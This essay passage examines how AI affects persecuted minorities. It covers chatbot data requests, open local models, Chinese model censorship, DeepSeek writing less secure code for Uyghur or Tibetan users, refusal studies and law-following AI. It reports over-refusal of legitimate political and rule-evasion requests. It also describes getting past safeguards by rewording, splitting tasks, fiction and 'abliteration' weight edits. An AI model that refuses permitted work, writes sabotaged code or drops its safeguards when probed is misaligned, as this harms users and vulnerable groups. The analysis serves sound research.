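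A chat history can reveal much more than an email account, because people ask chatbots things they haven't told anyone else. A woman may ask whether a marriage certificate from a banned church is valid, how to hide a Bible and which border crossings are open. Police who read these questions would learn her religion and her plans, and would have evidence against her.

Chatbot companies have reported few government requests for user data. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user information or content in the second half of 2024 and disclosed data from 132 accounts. Google, which runs email, maps and phones, now receives well over 100,000 requests for user data every six months. Requests for chats are likely to become more common as police learn what information chatbot companies store. Transparency reports usually count requests without identifying the targets, so readers can't tell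 how many involved religion or ethnicity.

In 2025, *Forbes* reported on what seemed to be the first known US search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. The administrator of a child abuse website had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. Investigators looking for the administrator asked OpenAI for details of the person who had entered those prompts.

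This was a legitimate investigation, but the technique could do great damage in a persecution. With an ordinary warrant, the police start with a suspect and request that person's records. If they instead start with a text, they could demand the name of everyone who asked a chatbot to translate a certain hymn. One demand might expose an entire congregation, including members the police had never heard of.

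Deleting a chat protects a user only if the company deletes its copy too. In May 2025, a judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would normally have deleted. The requirement to keep new chats ended that September. The dispute had nothing to do with policing, but it left OpenAI holding conversations that millions of people thought they had erased.

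Companies may also contact the police on their own initiative. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it could refer users to law enforcement if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. That policy could save lives, but a government could easily abuse it if it were able to add "extremism" to the grounds for referral and define an unregistered prayer meeting as extremist.

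### The US government and new models

A government can also influence which models the public gets. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the US government came to do this. In June, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

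But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After seeing Anthropic lose its best models for almost three weeks, other companies have good reason to regard the voluntary framework as compulsory.

The government may need early access to test whether a model can help people build weapons or attack computer networks. Nobody has shown that it has used this access to investigate a minority. Still, the same arrangement would be useful to a persecuting government. Even 30 days of exclusive access to a model that was better at identifying anonymous writers would let an agency run it on years of stored posts before bloggers could test their own writing against it.

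Export controls could also limit the help a minority gets from supporters abroad. An order that restricts a model to Americans would cut off a Uyghur organization in Munich as well as a police office in Urumqi, unless the order made an exception for the organization. A model that the organization had already downloaded would keep working.

### Companies that refuse

A company can most reliably resist a demand for data by not having the data. In 2016, a US grand jury subpoenaed Signal for information about two phone numbers. One had no Signal account. For the other, Signal could provide only the account's creation time and the date it last connected to the service. Signal had designed the app to keep almost no data, so it didn't have to defy the subpoena to protect the user.

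A chatbot company can't copy this completely, because its model has to process the user's words. It can delete them soon afterwards, or run the model in sealed hardware of the kind the Human Rights Foundation's app offers. Most companies keep chats longer so users can return to them.

Companies can also help users by telling them about a demand. In 2025, Homeland Security asked Meta to identify who ran MontCo Community Watch, a set of accounts that reported on immigration agents in a Pennsylvania county. Meta notified the person behind the accounts, who might otherwise never have known about the demand. That person challenged it in court with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, and the department withdrew it in January 2026 before a judge ruled.

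When a company can't challenge a state's demands in an independent court, it may have to leave the country. In 2010, after discovering an attack on its systems that had targeted Chinese human rights activists' email, Google stopped censoring its search results in China and redirected users to its Hong Kong site. Google no longer took part in the censorship, but most people in China kept using Baidu, which still censored its results. Leaving keeps a company from harming its users, but they then need another service.

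In a 2026 dispute over a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for all lawful purposes. It said that it had no interest in illegally spying on Americans and that a supplier shouldn't dictate how the military uses its tools.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for companies that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give in. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

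Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were mixed. On March 26, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's speech. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate challenge.

Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. In 2020, *Vice* reported that the US military was buying location data from ordinary apps, and that Muslim Pro, an app that reminds Muslims when to pray, was among those supplying data to the industry. A ban on unlawful surveillance wouldn't cover such purchases if they are legal, so Anthropic's restriction went further than the law.

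The restriction didn't offer the same protection to minorities in other countries, though, because Amodei supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence. The Pentagon could also still get AI from OpenAI, which announced its own agreement on the day of Hegseth's announcement and said that the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

A government that wants AI for surveillance needs only one capable supplier. If there are five, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, there is a 67% chance that at least one will agree. Real companies influence one another, so a public refusal might encourage others to refuse, or punishing a company that refuses might frighten the others into agreeing.

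To cut a minority off from AI, however, the government has to stop every supplier its members can reach. If each of five suppliers has an 80% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 33%. Competition therefore makes it harder to deny AI to the police but easier for a minority to keep using it, especially if some companies are in countries where the minority's government has little influence. Having several suppliers helps much less when everyone has to go through the same app store, as ICEBlock's users did.

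## Models that run on one's own device

Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own laptop doesn't need an account, a subscription or an internet connection once she has downloaded the file or copied it from a friend's memory stick. No company receives her chats, so none can ban her, report her or hand them over. During Iran's internet shutdown in January, she could still have used a local model to translate and draft, but she couldn't have sent anybody the results.

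Her laptop may keep its own record of her chats, which police can read if they seize the laptop unlocked. Heavy use of the model could also attract attention in a place like Xinjiang, where the police app flagged households that used too much electricity. A desktop with a top gaming graphics card can draw as much power as a small heater, but a laptop uses far less. In China, having an ordinary Chinese open model is probably less suspicious than reaching Claude through a VPN, since many students and programmers have one.

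### What phones, laptops and servers can run

The main limit is memory. Developers give a model's size in parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and the device has to hold all of them:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often release models with 16 bits per parameter. Users can compress them to about four bits, usually with a modest loss of quality. The table is based on four bits per parameter and excludes the extra memory a model needs for the text it is processing. The sizes of Inkling and Kimi K3 come from Tunguz (2026).

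| Model | Parameters | Memory needed | What could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2 GB | A recent phone |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 18 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | A small server or an expensive desktop |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 490 GB | A server with several data-center chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | At least ten Nvidia H200 chips |

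A version of the phone-sized model released in August 2025 scored 66% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, according to its developer. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 54% in May 2024. But small models know fewer facts than large ones.

The laptop model is much more useful. It scores about 145 on the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That is level with Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, and 13 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2026. GPT-5.5 scores about eight points above GPT-5. Epoch tested the version that Alibaba, the model's developer, runs on its own servers, so a compressed copy may do somewhat worse.

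Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from six to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for benchmarks than large ones.

### How far the best open models trail

Most estimates of the gap between the best open and closed models in 2026 fall between three and eight months. Epoch found that the gap averaged four months from January to May. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concludes that the model was probably the best open model at the time and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI had earlier estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, was about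 eight months behind the best US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity, which matters for both hacking phones and protecting them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind in October.

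Public tests may make open models look better than they are. On a well-known set of programming problems, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a test that CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train on it, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

A short delay can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of difficult benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that a closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model ​already scored 60.

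Most people also can't run the best open model at home. CAISI used data-center chips to run GLM-5.2. Ahmad Osman forecasts that an equally capable model will fit on one gaming graphics card by late 2027 (AI Engineer, 2026).

### States with the same models

The police can download any model a dissident can, and they can afford the hardware for the largest versions. Some of the surveillance operators whom Klein described to Axios have already moved to open models, and no provider can shut off the local models that Mali's platform uses.

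Open models also let states avoid refusals. According to Anthropic, Claude declined several requests from the operator who was targeting Uyghurs in Syria, including some for covert interrogation. CAISI points out that an operator can remove an open model's refusals. Even without that change, GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's ten tests of building attacks on software.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. Epoch AI reports that the attacks needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 per Firefox release. Tor's browser uses Firefox's code, so some of its users might be exposed to similar attacks. A police force that spent $1,000 on an attack could try it on everyone it was watching, until they received the update.

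The state can also do much more work with the same model. A laptop that processes 500 tokens a second can process about 43 million a day, far more than a congregation needs for its letters and court papers. The national surveillance program in the earlier example processes 50 billion tokens a day. That would take the computing power of about 1,200 such laptops, which a government could easily buy.

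Relying on a weaker local model is most dangerous for anonymous writers, because stronger models are much better at identifying them. A blogger who checks his posts with a laptop model may miss clues to his identity that a model on the police's servers will find.

### What Chinese models say about persecuted groups

Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model, but its developer has already shaped the answers it gives. Many leading open models are Chinese, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM.

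Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government between versions of each request. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of those set in a foreign democracy. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Kimi provided a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities.

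The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests for help with organizing, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They often refused even when the organizing was in support of the government. A small movement that relies on such a model may therefore often be refused help with organizing, the work it most needs done. Some of these refusals may come from filters on the companies' servers, which someone running the model locally would avoid. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate those from the models' own refusals. They also found that rewording a request often got past the refusal.

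A false answer is worse than a refusal because the user may not notice that it is false. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur cultural traditions. It replied that the government had always been committed to protecting them. The researchers chose questions because the model tended to answer them badly, so their results don't show how often it gives false answers in general.

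A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Someone who reads English can therefore get a franker answer from the same model. CAISI did not publish results for Uyghur or Tibetan.

Users can also choose a different model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, and ten of the models treated these claims much like any other political topic.

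A model from an American developer is not necessarily neutral, however. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested Bolt, a model from the American company Nvidia that runs on one gaming graphics card. When Ko asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, using the simplified characters of mainland China, the model's probability of answering yes was 91%. The probability fell to 6% when Ko asked the same question in the traditional characters used in Taiwan.

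Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, also examined 740,000 Chinese web documents. Text about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as text in traditional characters did. A model can apparently absorb a government's views from its training text even if nobody intended to censor the model. This could affect any minority whose persecutors write most of the online text about it.

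### Code written for Uyghurs and Tibetans

Political training may also affect technical work. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reported tests of DeepSeek-R1. The American security company ran the open model itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not explain the results. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and repeated each combination five times, for 30,250 requests. An AI judge rated the security of the code. On a sample of 85 answers, the judge was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code, measured against a human reviewer.

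DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request didn't say who the code was for, and 27.2% of the time when it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

The Tibet figure represents 68 flawed programs out of 250, compared with about 48 expected from the baseline. With 121 descriptions, one or two might differ that much from the baseline by chance. But CrowdStrike reports that mentioning Uyghurs, Tibet or Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the pattern.

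A follow-up test is more alarming for a minority. CrowdStrike asked the model for a web app for Uyghurs, and it produced one with a sign-up form and an administrator's page that exposed users' data to anyone, without a login. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The flaws were much less severe when the model built a website for a football fan club.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to sabotage anyone. It suggests that the model learned to associate these groups with something bad, and that this affected the code it wrote. Newer models may behave differently. A Uyghur organization can avoid the problem by describing the website it wants as a choir's, and should have a different model check the code before storing any members' names.

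### Attempts to remove the censorship

The most popular way to uncensor an open model is "abliteration". Engineers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and treat the average difference as the direction that produces refusals. They then edit the weights so that the model can no longer move in that direction. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, one version of the edit is:

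new weights = (I − rrᵀ) × old weights

Here the identity matrix I leaves the weights unchanged, and subtracting rrᵀ removes the part that points along r. The edit adds no new knowledge. Ko found that it stopped a recent Qwen model from refusing questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but the model still said Taiwan was part of the People's Republic. In Bolt, the edit barely changed the political position. Adding a four-sentence instruction before each question worked much better, and the edited Qwen model then scored at least 0.93 on a scale where 1 is Taiwan's official position and −1 is Beijing's.

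Another approach is to draw out facts the model already contains. Casademunt and colleagues asked a small Qwen model each question ten times, and its answers together contained 26% of the relevant facts. After they trained it on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, the figure rose to 73%. Giving a model 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions also helped and requires no technical skill. No method they tried removed all the falsehoods.

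A third method, distillation, trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test by the American company CTGT. A DeepSeek model produced the answer that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but a model that CTGT had distilled from it produced the answer that there was. CTGT tested only one pair of models.

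Other evidence is mixed. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work finding that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 inherited its censorship. Casademunt and colleagues found that one such model gave far fewer false answers than the original, while CrowdStrike found that the same distilled model often showed even stronger biases than the original in the code it wrote. Someone who downloads an "uncensored" model should therefore test it on questions whose answers she knows and on the kind of work she wants it to do.

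### Minority languages

A model that gives honest answers in English may still be of little use to someone who reads only Uyghur. In 2025, Chen Zhang and colleagues tested open models on Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian and found they did poorly on tasks that depend heavily on grammar. Developers may not check a model for bias in other languages. Nvidia says it tested Bolt for unwanted bias only in English and does not promise equal performance across languages, as Ko notes.

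Local models can be slow in these languages as well. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. At the extreme, a reply that takes a laptop 30 seconds in English would take more than seven minutes.

Open weights let a community improve a model by training it on the community's own books and recordings. Tibetan exiles have the skills to do this. In 2023, the monk Geshe Lobsang Monlam launched Monlam AI, which offers translation and speech tools for Tibetan. But the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in late 2025 that Chinese institutions were building models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor what people say in those languages. Chinese police can also use any better Uyghur model that exiles publish.

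### A minimum that keeps rising

Gladstein's claim that open models "level the playing field" is therefore only partly right. Open models give a minority a minimum level of help that is very hard for a government or company to take away. This help is already useful for translating a summons or drafting a petition, but much less useful for hiding.

The minimum level of AI that people can run on their own devices should also keep rising. If Epoch's estimate still holds, someone with a single gaming card will be able to run a model about as good as today's best by the end of 2027. That depends on developers continuing to release open models. If they stopped, the copies on people's laptops would keep working, but the state's models could keep improving.

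## AI that refuses to take part in persecution

Open models help arm the targets of persecution. Developers can also deny help to the persecutor by building models that refuse some requests no matter who makes them. In the contest formula, if AI makes both sides five times as effective, the 5% group has a 26% chance of defending itself. If refusals held the state's gain to threefold, the group's chance would rise to 37%. If the state's gain stayed fivefold, AI would have to make the group more than eight times as effective to give it the same chance.

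Today's main commercial models already refuse some requests, so they are not purely intent-aligned. Anthropic, for example, prohibits using Claude to profile people or watch them without their consent. These models' record gives some idea of how much refusal adds to the protection of minorities.

### What refusals have stopped

An Iranian operator was building fake pages for censorship-circumvention tools to infect visitors' devices inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests, but it was less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller pieces.

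In the other cases in Anthropic's September report, Claude also usually refused the most blatant part of a job but helped with the rest. It refused the two Iranian security units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it wrote much of their surveillance software. It refused to write a "stability maintenance" report for the Chinese police academy student, then named ten people for "control" after a new prompt. In a linked operation, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. It refused to create fake personas on a large scale for the operator pursuing Uyghurs in Syria, but it drafted that operator's recruitment messages.

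These cases probably make refusals look less effective than they are, because an official who gave up after the first refusal would not appear in the report.

Liu and colleagues compare refusals to what the political scientist Margaret Roberts calls friction. Censorship that takes effort to get around deters most people, even though determined people still manage it. Refusals may therefore protect a minority better from its neighbors than from the state. A landlord who asks a chatbot which applicants probably belong to the minority may drop the idea when it declines, but a security office has staff whose job is to keep trying. Nobody appears to have measured how often refusals deter people like the landlord.

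Tests show the same weakness as Anthropic's cases. In March 2026, Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios, many drawn from the methods of past authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when Hall asked for a routine change to software whose code revealed an authoritarian purpose, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database. A police department that wants such a system will mostly make requests like these, since building software consists largely of routine changes.

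ChatGPT did much worse in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, in which Hussain and Vincent sent 110 requests to its free public version between March and May 2026. It gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plain requests. When the researchers repeated the unsuccessful ones with a standard introduction meant to weaken its safeguards, it helped with eight more. It also helped with 40 of 55 requests that used fiction, claims of authority or other tricks. The table includes only the results for the plain requests as first asked.

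| Category | Example | Requests that got substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Combined systems | Facial recognition with social scoring | 11 of 12 |
| Infrastructure | A city camera network | 12 of 15 |
| Individual targeting | Profiling a named person | 12 of 17 |
| Private traits | Inferring immigration status | 11 of 16 |
| Computer code | Matching faces in photos | 11 of 17 |
| Automated monitoring | Following activists' posts | 8 of 15 |
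| Disinformation and censorship | Fabricated news articles | 8 of 18 |

These rates apply only to this set of surveillance requests. Hussain and Vincent developed the requests by trial and error on ChatGPT, and one person judged the answers. The wording probably explains much of the difference from Hall's results. Hall's direct requests were explicit about their purpose, whereas a request for a system that matches faces across 500 cameras could come from an airport. Some refusals also still included help. For example, ChatGPT refused to help identify or suppress dissidents, then described how a government could combine camera footage, phone metadata and social media to find protest organizers.

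A model that refused everything that might serve a persecutor would also refuse legitimate requests. Investigators, for example, use face matching to identify soldiers in videos of war crimes.

### Refusals that hinder the targets

People facing persecution often have to break rules, and models tend to refuse to help with that. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 test cases with the help of an AI and gave them to 18 versions of models from seven families. In most of the cases, someone wants to get around a rule that is unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by an authority with no right to impose it.

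The models declined to help with 75.4% of these requests. Many answers offered sympathy or pointed to official channels, which are of little use when officials are the threat. Even among requests that didn't need information that could be dangerous in itself, the models declined 59.6%. In one case, a journalist working under censorship asked two models for the same help, and one gave useful advice while the other refused.

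The models distinguished between rules to some extent, helping with 32.9% of requests to evade an illegitimate authority, compared with 4.2% of requests to evade a fair rule. A more obliging model doesn't necessarily have better judgment. Grok 4 helped people evade bad rules most often, at 58%, but it also helped them evade a third of the fair ones. Many of the cases involve landlords, employers or clubs, so the overall figures are only a rough guide to how models would treat a member of a banned church.

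*Blind Refusal*, a piece by the same researchers in the newsletter Philosophy of Computing, compares their findings with Hall's and concludes that models tend to carry out authoritarian directives and not to help people evade them. It adds that a follow-up study based on Hall's scenarios found the same deference to authority. For a minority, this could be worse than no refusals at all. If refusals limited the state's gain from AI to threefold but the minority's to twofold, the 5% group's chance would fall from 26% to 19%.

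Refusals can also hinder people who criticize a government from abroad. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online speech, asked ten models for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that allow free speech and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. The Board sent the requests from Australia, where the restrictive countries' laws don't apply, but Gemini 3 Pro still declined to write a protest flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned the Thai law against insulting the monarchy.

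One reply from Claude Opus 4 included a warning that such material could put people at risk. That warning is sensible for someone about to hand out flyers in Bangkok, but an exile in Sydney may already understand the danger better than the model could explain it. The Board used only a few prompts and couldn't tell whether deliberate rules or patterns in the training data caused the difference.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, American models seldom refused to express a political opinion, but they refused 15% of requests for help with lawful, peaceful organizing. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. They also evaded political requests without openly refusing in 23% of their answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. A user who gets a vague answer may not realize that the model could have given a better one.

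In a separate set of requests for help with authoritarian projects, an automated search for new wordings got past 74.5% of the Chinese models' refusals in English. A member of a minority could also try rewording a request, but unlike a security officer, they would have to fear that each attempt adds to a record that the provider must give to the police.

### Values as a check on the majority

The case for value alignment is strongest when a majority supports the persecution. Elections won't stop it, and the minority is still outnumbered even with its own AI assistants. But a widely used model that refused to compile lists of worshippers would refuse everyone who asked.

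Persecution has relied on clerks, guards and technicians, and some of them have refused to take part or quietly obstructed it. René Carmille, who ran the statistical service in Vichy France, reportedly stalled the processing of census data on Jews. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in Dachau. If obedient AI agents replaced such officials, a government would no longer risk having them refuse or obstruct its orders on grounds of conscience.

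Anthropic makes a similar argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But it also tells Claude not to sabotage work it objects to. Carmille's obstruction worked only while the Germans didn't notice it, whereas a state whose model openly refuses knows at once that it needs another one. Developers have good reason to accept this limitation, since nobody could trust a hospital's AI if it might secretly sabotage work it disapproved of.

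Supporters of intent alignment reply that people disagree about morality, so it is unclear whose values a developer should build in. Respectable people have often held values that supported persecution. In 1952, when a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing for having sex with a man, many doctors regarded homosexuality as an illness. An AI with the values respectable people held then might well have helped the police find gay men. Value alignment mainly protects minorities that developers already think deserve protection.

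Refusal also gives developers power over governments. In the dispute over Anthropic's Pentagon contract, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Hall sets out the broader objection that private companies shouldn't overrule an elected government, and adds that a model that refused anything open to misuse would be useless to most legitimate institutions. A company could also use this power to make its model refuse to help a minority. Many Americans regard the current immigration arrests as ordinary law enforcement and would probably see a model's refusal to assist as a company overruling an election.

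Hall thinks both sides are partly right. Models should first become able to recognize the purpose of the systems they work on, and then democratic, regulatory and contractual rules should determine how the models respond.

Moral disagreement is a weaker objection when the list of refusals is short. People who disagree about abortion and taxes can agree that an AI should not help choose which families to detain based on their religion. Even a short list needs interpretation, though, because governments rarely describe persecution in those terms. Chinese officials called the camps in Xinjiang vocational centers, and a model that accepted that description might have helped assign detainees to them as "trainees".

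### Following the law instead

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose a check that doesn't depend on developers' morals. An AI agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law, so it would refuse illegal orders and would not break the law to carry out legal ones. They consider this most important in high-stakes settings such as government, where they want agents to obey, among other things, the core of constitutional and criminal law.

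Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gives several reasons to prefer law to moral principles. Laws have more legitimacy than a company's values because elected legislatures make them. They are also written down in recognized places and are usually more precise than moral rules, and courts can settle disputes about them. The case is stronger for government agents because lawsuits and prosecutions restrain officials only weakly. Officials may have legal immunity or hope for a pardon, and the public usually pays the damages.

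A law-following agent would help when officials break their own country's law. If one had been in charge of deportations, it would not have sent a man to Mexico hours after a judge ordered his release. In Mali, Claude was helping to build the national surveillance platform when the consultant asked to drop the warrant requirement from the dossier tool. A law-following agent would have kept that requirement wherever Malian law required a court order.

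But the proposal doesn't protect a minority when the law itself orders the persecution. A law-following agent would have classified people by their grandparents, as the Nuremberg Laws required. It could have done more harm than a human official, because it would have rejected the false evidence of ancestry that Hans Calmeyer accepted in the occupied Netherlands. The workshop also discussed the danger of "perfect enforcement". If the minority's own assistants obeyed every law, they would refuse to help a banned congregation meet.

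In a discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early post on the idea, O'Keefe gave a partial answer, explaining that such an AI would follow only "some defined set" of laws. A critic replied that an AI that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. That doesn't hold when the people the AI works for want the persecution, so even a few rules against torture, arbitrary detention and genocide would matter a great deal to a minority. Governments could also require their own AI agents to follow such rules without imposing the same limits on citizens' assistants.

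Human rights law could supply those rules where national law violates human rights. The Oversight Board takes this approach to speech, citing UN principles under which companies should look for ways to honor human rights when they face conflicting demands. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects minorities' right to practice their religion and use their language. Most governments have ratified this treaty, so a developer who relied on it would have a better answer to the question of whose values to build in.

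The treaty still leaves governments room to object. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The treaty also allows limits on religious practice for reasons such as public safety, which a persecuting government will claim to be protecting. Human rights bodies sometimes disagree about such limits. The European Court of Human Rights upheld France's ban on face veils in public in 2014, but the UN Human Rights Committee found in 2018 that the ban had violated two women's rights. An AI asked to help enforce the ban could cite an international authority for helping or for refusing.

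Someone also has to make the government's AI follow these rules. A persecuting state can train its own model or remove the refusals from an open one. A requirement to follow them is therefore most likely to help if a country adopts it before it starts persecuting a minority. The majority could later repeal the requirement, but would have to do so in public, which might give the minority some warning.
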